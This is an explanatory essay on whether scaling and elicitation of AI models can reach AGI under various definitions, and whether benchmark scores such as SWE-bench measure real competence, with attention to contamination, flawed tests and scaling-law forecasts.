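# Can scaling and elicitation produce AGI, and do benchmark scores measure general competence?

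## Scaling, elicitation and benchmarks: the terms of the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and which people the system must match. Several companies are trying to build AGI. In September 2026, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI thought AGI might have arrived, or might be about to arrive, with its new model GPT-6 Astra.

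The companies plan to train larger models on more data with more computing power (scaling) and to get better performance from each trained model (elicitation). Most of the evidence that this plan is working comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

### How a model comes to fix a bug

A small fault in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python, shows what each stage of the process contributes. Django checks new usernames against a pattern that allows letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches either the end of a text or the point just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. The repair replaces the dollar sign with a stricter code in two places. Both the fault and the repair appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified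 no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a coding benchmark.

The first stage is pretraining. A model is a very large network whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. Developers have it predict what comes next in text and other data, and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. These totals cover all of Astra's training, not only pretraining. The text includes web pages, technical documentation and source code. OpenAI also used material generated by its earlier models, and examples of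 office work that experienced professionals helped produce.

Pretraining exposes a model to many patterns like Django's and to pages explaining how the dollar sign behaves. But it only trains the model to continue text in likely ways, so the model may follow a bug report with a fix or, just as easily, with another bug report.

Reinforcement learning changes which of these the model produces. Developers give the model tasks, score its attempts and adjust its weights to make the better attempts more likely. Sometimes the scores reflect people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring. Bug fixing suits this well because developers can run a project's tests after each attempt and give no credit to a repair that still lets the line break through. Training on many such tasks makes the model better at finding faults and writing changes that pass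 the tests, though some of those changes won't satisfy the person who reported the bug.

Each use of the trained model also takes computing power, known as inference compute. The model can answer at once, or it can first write out a long series of intermediate steps. A quick answer to the Django bug might correct one pattern and miss the same mistake in a second, which handles usernames in other alphabets. A longer answer leaves room to check for it, and developers now train models to use that room. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra inference compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger.

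A language model produces text, and other software, called the harness, has to turn that text into action. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes the harness as managing data retrieval, running the tools and feeding the results back to the model. For the Django bug, a harness would open the project, show the model the files it requests, apply the edit, run whatever tests are available and return any error messages, continuing in a loop until the work was finished or the budget ran out. A model working in such a loop is an agent. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do by itself, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

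### Where scaling stops and elicitation starts

In clear cases, scaling produces a different model, while elicitation changes what people get out of an existing one. For example, a model ten times larger, trained on more code, may find bugs that the old one would have missed under any instructions. Telling the old model to run the tests before it finishes may also raise the number of bugs it fixes, without changing its weights.

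Scaling and elicitation can nevertheless produce the same improvement. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as prompting, tool use and choosing the best of several answers, and estimated how much extra training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures come from a survey of existing results on 2023 models, so they shouldn't be applied to current models. The general lesson has held up better. If a model does badly with a poor prompt and no tools, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do, and it may be capable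 of much more.

Fine-tuning also blurs the line, because it alters the weights but people still count it as elicitation. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes to sort cases by their effect. Further training counts as elicitation if it only makes the model more reliable at something already within its reach, and as creation if it extends that reach. If reinforcement learning raises a pretrained model's success rate on the Django bug from 3 attempts in 100 to 95, it has elicited a capability. If the trained model also repairs a fault that the earlier one never solved in any number of attempts, the training has created a capability. Reinforcement learning and training on worked examples can each do either, so knowing which technique was used is not enough to classify a case.

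This seems the right way to draw the line, but it is hard to apply because what a model can "reach" depends on how many attempts someone is willing to pay for. A repair that turns up once in ten million tries is technically within reach but of no practical use. If a training method made that repair routine, most people would say it had created an ability.

Long reasoning causes a different confusion because it resembles both elicitation and scaling. Giving a model an hour instead of a minute leaves its weights unchanged, as elicitation does, but it takes chips and electricity, as training does, and works best on models trained for it. In practice, people call it scaling inference compute when they want to know how results improve with spending, and elicitation when they want to know what a particular model can do.

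### What a score measures

The Django bug is one of 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2024 and that the industry widely used to track progress in coding. The problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the bug report and the code as it was before the repair, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, while others pass both before and after and catch repairs that break something else. The model must pass all the tests to solve a problem, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

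A score of 80% therefore shows only that a model fixed 400 old bugs in one harness. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) points out that most benchmark harnesses lack the house rules, private code and competing tools of a working programmer's set-up, and compares this to testing a pilot in a simulator with perfect weather and no other aircraft. Agents are also harder to test than chatbots because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, they act over many turns, change the things they are working on and adapt to what happens.

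*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself, for example by treating good marks on a set of mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning". Whether this is justified depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that they could not verify directly. Establishing construct validity includes checking that the tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability. Predictive validity is a more practical criterion, which is how well a score forecasts performance on something outside the test.

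The written theory test for new drivers has good construct validity as a test of knowing the rules of the road if its questions cover them evenly. It has very little as a test of driving, since no question requires anyone to steer. It could still have some predictive validity if people who get high marks go on to have fewer accidents, perhaps because careful people also study for the test. An insurer could then use the marks without needing to know the reason. But if the question paper leaked, marks would go up without the roads getting safer, and the insurer's forecasts would go wrong even though the test hadn't changed.

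SWE-bench Verified was contaminated in this way, meaning that its questions or answers had got into models' training data. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the catalogue number of the username task, the model returned details of the bug report and the fix, including the new pattern and the line numbers. Every frontier model in the audit could reproduce specifics of at least some tasks.

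The audit also found errors that pushed scores down. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so they rejected many correct repairs. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

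### Two questions that people run together

Whether scaling and elicitation can bring an AI system up to a given standard is a question about methods, separate from the measurement question of whether anyone could tell from its scores that it had reached that standard. People arguing about AGI often shift from one question to the other, and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to both.

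*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, shows that AI-written code can pass a benchmark's automatic tests without being good enough for a project to accept. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 repairs by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. Because reviewers are not perfectly consistent, the maintainers also judged 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, and METR adjusted the models' results accordingly. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected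 repairs were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different code or failed to fix the bug.

The scores overstated what the models delivered, and anyone who took 60% to mean that a model could deal with 60% of real bug reports was badly misled. But the methods behind the models may have been good enough to reach that level, and METR was careful to leave that question open. The models had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get, and METR thought better prompting and elicitation would probably fix many of the problems. Scores can also understate ability, as when a model wrote a correct repair but failed for lack of a function called `get_annotation`.

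By late 2026, models with near-perfect scores on some benchmarks still fell short on professional work. At launch, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and, in OpenAI's own harness, almost 100% on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

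Some people expect more training with present methods to close this gap. Others think these methods lack something essential. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet. And some argue that high benchmark scores overstate what the models can do. This last claim is about measurement, so a person can accept it and still expect scaling to succeed.

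## What would count as artificial general intelligence

People who disagree about whether scaling will produce AGI often define AGI differently. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology to describe machines that could rival the human brain and replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues write in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same name in 2001. Since then, companies and researchers have defined AGI by the work a system can do, how it ranks against people, how efficiently it learns, or the breadth of its abilities alone. A model can easily meet one of these definitions without meeting another.

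### Outperforming people at work

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because it concerns results people care about, regardless of how the system gets them. But "most" could refer to occupations, tasks or wages, and the charter doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform or whether physical work such as bricklaying counts. In *Position* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper on defining AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

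Morris and colleagues also object that a definition based on economic value may miss part of intelligence, since abilities such as emotional intelligence have no clear price. Such a definition also seems to require that someone put the system to work. An AI might be able to do an auditor's whole job while the law still requires a human signature. They argue that AGI should depend on what a system could do, because otherwise a change in the law could turn a system into AGI without any change to the system.

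For several years, the term AGI also had legal force. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, would have lost its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board had declared AGI, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. The contract did not define the term, so in 2023 the companies added a second trigger, a profit threshold reportedly around $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. Profit was a poor test of AGI because, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes, the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

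### Ranking systems against people

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues proposed a scale rather than a single threshold. It rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard).

An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system must reach a level on most non-physical tasks to be rated at that level, and these tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. An uneven system is therefore rated at the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple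 code but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated them "Emerging AGI".

"Levels of AGI" describes its "Competent AGI" level as the closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. It places OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Exceptional. On this scale, announcing AGI under the charter is a much bigger claim than announcing it in the older sense.

The scale divides performance more finely than generality, which it classes only as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality. Their criticism has some merit, because a model that handled every kind of office work but could not learn from a new colleague would be hard to classify as either narrow or general.

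Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with a framework by Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, kept private to avoid contamination. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate what share of them the system beats on each faculty.

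The Levels compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, whereas the newer framework uses a cross-section of the population. Many adults can barely play chess, so a weak chess program would beat the median adult but lose to the median person who plays seriously. On the other hand, the Levels require success only on most tasks, while Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some things most people can do. They do not name a pass mark. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it, though the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that.

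The profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems. The researchers could not rate real systems reliably because good tests were missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the existing good tests were public.

### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that measuring intelligence by skill is a mistake, because developers can raise a system's skill at a given task as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the test differed from the practice.

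Chollet judges a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires skills. Suppose two chess programs play equally well, but one learned from millions of games and came with a library of openings, while the other learned the rules and studied fifty games. Chollet would call the second far more intelligent. His formal definition separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces for a task. During training, the learner gets feedback on its skill program and produces a better one. During evaluation, the finished program is tested in new situations. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the learner. By this definition, a language model's enormous training set counts against it, because the more practice it needed to acquire a skill, the less intelligence it shows by having that skill.

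A fair comparison between AI systems and people also requires both to start with similar knowledge. Chollet proposed tests that avoid language and learned symbols and assume only what psychologists think humans are born with, such as a basic sense of number and geometry and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

Chollet's definition sets no threshold for general intelligence. He regards generality as a spectrum and thinks it unsound to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense, because any system is general only over some range of tasks. The closest thing to a threshold is a system that learns as efficiently as people do across the range of things people can learn.

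### Ten domains and a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To score systems numerically against this definition, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests.

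"A Definition of AGI" takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, gives each one 10 points and divides those points among narrower abilities. A grader sets the model tasks of each kind and awards the points, and the total out of 100 is the model's AGI score. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 7 on reasoning, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adapting to unstated rules. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.

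| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a three-city trip with limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
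| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Anyone can grade a model against the definition's descriptions, using whatever tests are best at the time and rewording questions to catch memorised answers. Because the questions are not fixed, the definition is harder to train for than an ordinary benchmark, but two graders may disagree.

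GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it was 57% of the way to AGI in any sense useful for forecasting. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and with those weights, remembering yesterday's conversation counts as much as all of mathematics. Scoring 100% is also harder than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of everything on the list. A lawyer who had forgotten calculus would fall short. The score was not meant to predict how many jobs AI could take over, since it leaves out specialised professional knowledge.

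These figures are out of date. In August 2026 the project's page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for models released in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but that forecast is hard to check without newer scores.

A new grader would first have to decide how to treat memory. GPT-5 got zero for storing new memories because it kept nothing from one session to the next. Developers can work around this by giving a model a very long text to consult, or a harness that saves notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, partly because the workarounds fail on tasks that build on weeks of experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they admit that this is like saying people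 become more intelligent when given a calculator. The same product could therefore fail on memory under one approach and pass under the other.

### When an average hides a gap

A system could get full marks for nine of the ten abilities and zero for storing memories, and still score 90% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) rejects the plain average because it lets strength in one area make up for failure in another.

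If a system scores 90% in nine domains and 1% in the tenth, its average score (the arithmetic mean) is 81%. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is about 57%. The harmonic mean, ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is 9%.

The choice of mean also affects how much a given improvement raises the score. If developers raise the weak domain from 1% to 10%, the arithmetic mean rises by less than a point, while the geometric mean jumps to 72% and the harmonic mean to 50%. Raising a strong domain by the same nine points, from 90% to 99%, increases the arithmetic mean by the same amount but barely changes the other two.

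All three belong to one family. Raise each score to a power *p*, average the results and take the *p*-th root. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, while the geometric mean is what the formula approaches as *p* nears zero. Fourati does not pick one value. The coherence measure is the average result over every *p* from −1 to 1, so a system does well only if its total holds up as the penalty for weak spots gets harsher. GPT-4 gets 7% on this measure and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

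The objection to plain averages is sound, but the new numbers are fragile. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on how tiny that number is. If the lowest possible score were 1%, it would be about 39%. Fourati also cites as support that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to agree. The measure is better for showing that a model's abilities are uneven than for estimating how far away AGI is.

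### Breadth without a performance bar

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. They treat generality and level of intelligence as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they could barely form a sentence. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser.

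Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word is an unusual specialised task, because doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. Once a model has learned to do it, people can ask it for an open-ended range of things that nobody trained it to do. Human brains are an obvious counterexample, since people who lose their language after an injury can still do mathematics or play chess. He replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

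Morris and colleagues accept that breadth is essential but do not think it is enough. They do not consider a model general in a useful sense if it can attempt any mathematics problem but often gets the answer wrong. Their scale still has a place for the essay's position, at "Emerging AGI". Both sides roughly agree on what the models of 2023 could do, so much of their disagreement is about the meaning of the word. But if AGI arrived in 2023, the term cannot also mark the point when machines become able to do most jobs, which is how many people want to use it.

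### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked during the briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman did not say yes. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

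Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. About a week earlier, according to Huxiu, chief executive Sam Altman had said OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Around the same time, chief research officer Mark Chen estimated that the company was 80% of the way to AGI. Altman had also recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

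In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) compared the launch with the charter's definition. OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract, building a 3D game and filling in a draft tax return, and it published benchmark scores. This evidence falls far short of covering most economically valuable work, and Fried cautioned that nobody yet knew how well Astra would handle such tasks in the real world without critical errors.

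Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester sided with Huang, using criteria it had published a year earlier: learning, collaborating and building tools. But it conceded that Astra only just met the learning criterion, because the model lost what it had learned when a session ended.

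Others doubted that the tests could support the claim. In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was sure there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do that Astra couldn't. Brockman had emphasised Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, but the model scored only 62.7% with the organisers' own harness. The organisers called this meaningful progress but said they were not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Walsh pointed out that the test covers only one part of intelligence.

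Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the charter itself. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and she saw no reason why it should set the threshold for intelligence. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it against. That conclusion goes too far, because without a stable definition she can't rule out that Astra is AGI either. It makes more sense to ask which definitions Astra meets.

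### What could show that a system qualifies

Three months before the launch, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, had tried this exercise on a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions that count performance on tasks, and failed under the Levels, Hendrycks's ten abilities and Chollet's learning efficiency. The result under the economic definition was undetermined without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date. The analysis is more useful for showing that the claim takes its "well-educated adult" from a demanding definition but replaces that definition's full list of abilities with "many tasks", which is far easier to satisfy.

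A benchmark can show that a system meets a definition only if someone can turn the whole definition into tasks and score them. This is feasible for a list of mental abilities but much harder for "most economically valuable work", because a job also involves changing instructions, other people and consequences that appear months later. Even if the charter requires only the potential to do the work, the convincing evidence would come from systems doing it.

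| Definition | Where the bar lies | Could a benchmark show it met? | Where the best models stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Only in part; the main evidence has to come from real work | Not shown; Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but it has made no formal declaration |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | The median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Yes in principle, with a standard set of tasks that nobody has yet built | "Emerging" in 2023; now far above the bar in some areas, such as mathematics, but unproven on most tasks |
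| Burnell and colleagues | No official pass mark; above the median adult on all ten faculties is the natural one | Yes, once private tests exist for every faculty | No scores for real models in the framework |
| Chollet | No fixed line; human efficiency at learning across the human range | Only for the kinds of learning that the test covers | Astra is strong on unfamiliar puzzles; the wider range is untested |
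| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | Yes, with people grading the results | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025; no official score for 2026 models as of August |
| Fourati | 100%, with heavy penalties for weak areas | Yes, using the same tests | GPT-5 scored 24% in 2025 |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Yes; a demonstration of breadth is enough | Met since at least 2023 |

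## The case that more training of the present kind is enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has held roughly the same theory of AI progress since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in early 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks that clever new techniques matter very little and that progress depends on computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that still works at enormous scale, and some engineering to keep the calculations stable. Predicting text is one such goal, and reinforcement learning supplies others.

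Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He thinks the many methods behind modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

The argument has four premises:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add computing power and data.
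2. Models with lower error can do new things.
3. Developers will be able to keep adding resources.
4. The remaining gaps between AI and people are of a kind that has closed before.

If all four premises are true, developers can reach AGI under most definitions by continuing what they already do. Chollet's definition is an exception, since it counts heavy training against a system. Whether resources can keep growing depends mainly on the supply of chips, electricity and data. The other premises are about how models learn.

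### How prediction error falls

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure its error, developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and average the results over many tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

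In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell along smooth curves as they increased model size, data or computing power. Kaplan and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known version of these scaling laws:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from having too few weights, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from having too little text. Adding weights doesn't reduce B/Dᵇ, so developers have to increase both the weights and the training data. Researchers estimate E and the constants A, B, a and b from many smaller training runs.

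If they split their computing power sensibly between the two, the reducible error, meaning everything above E, shrinks as a power of the total computing power. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible error would take about a million times as much computing power.

The exponent of 0.05 comes from the 2020 work, which had no separate term for E. Hoffmann's constants imply an exponent of about 0.15, so a tenfold increase in computing power cuts the reducible part of the loss by 30%, but that part is a small share of the total. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times the computing power would lower it to about 1.86.

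The optimists know that these returns diminish steeply, but they are impressed by their regularity. In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an imaginary debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, the Believer cites OpenAI's report that it predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Being able to forecast the result of a training run gives a company good reason to pay for it.

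The formula also describes only one way of training, and developers keep finding better ones. Using small-scale experiments, Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) estimated that between 2019 and 2025 better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient.

Pachocki's essay included OpenAI's loss figures on code that the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model, which began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability the models gave to the right token (a geometric average) therefore rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that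 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Raschka concluded that pretraining had not hit a plateau, though he would have liked OpenAI to plot loss against computing power instead of dates. Plotted against dates, the chart can't show whether the improvement came from larger training runs or better training recipes. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a quirk of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits its test data was small. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

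### From lower error to new abilities

Predicting text well often requires knowledge of what the text describes. Patel's Believer argues that to predict the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* well, a model needs something like an understanding of the book's view of evolution. The Skeptic replies that compressing other people's discoveries is different from being able to make new ones.

The loss is an average over all tokens, and a token that decides whether a proof is valid counts no more than a comma. So even if the Believer is right, no one can tell from a smooth fall in loss which abilities will appear or when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of AI, wrote of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

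Abilities can also appear suddenly when the underlying improvement is gradual. If a task has 20 steps and every one must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who tests only whole tasks sees the model go from nearly useless to fairly dependable, although its accuracy at each step has risen only from 90% to 99%.

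Defenders answer that they don't need to forecast each ability separately. Scores averaged over many tests rise more steadily than scores on any one of them, and Kaplan says developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses past results to compare methods that predict a benchmark score directly from computing power or release date with methods that first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. Such methods can work for an existing benchmark, but they can't forecast an ability that has no test.

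Predictions of specific abilities from scaling curves have a poor record. In 2023, Patel's Skeptic extrapolated the curves to conclude that a model able to write a convincing scientific paper would need about 10³⁵ operations of training. By late 2026, AI had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Even if the model behind the proof used a thousand times more, the Skeptic's figure was a million times too high. This error helps the optimists' case, but it also means the curve did not predict their success.

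Pachocki has now made his own forecast, that "further transformative capabilities" will come at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He did not name the capabilities, which makes the forecast harder to check.

### More things to scale

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5.2 (late 2025) had similar pretraining losses. He attributes nearly all the progress between them to training after pretraining and to models that reason at length before answering.

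Patel's Believer had anticipated this. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct attempt if the model sometimes makes one. Once a pretrained model can write a working 500-line program in 1 of 100 attempts, developers can reward that attempt, and the success rate may climb to 10 in 100 and then 90. They can then move on to 1,000-line programs. At the time, the Skeptic could fairly reply that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning adds to a language model's underlying abilities.

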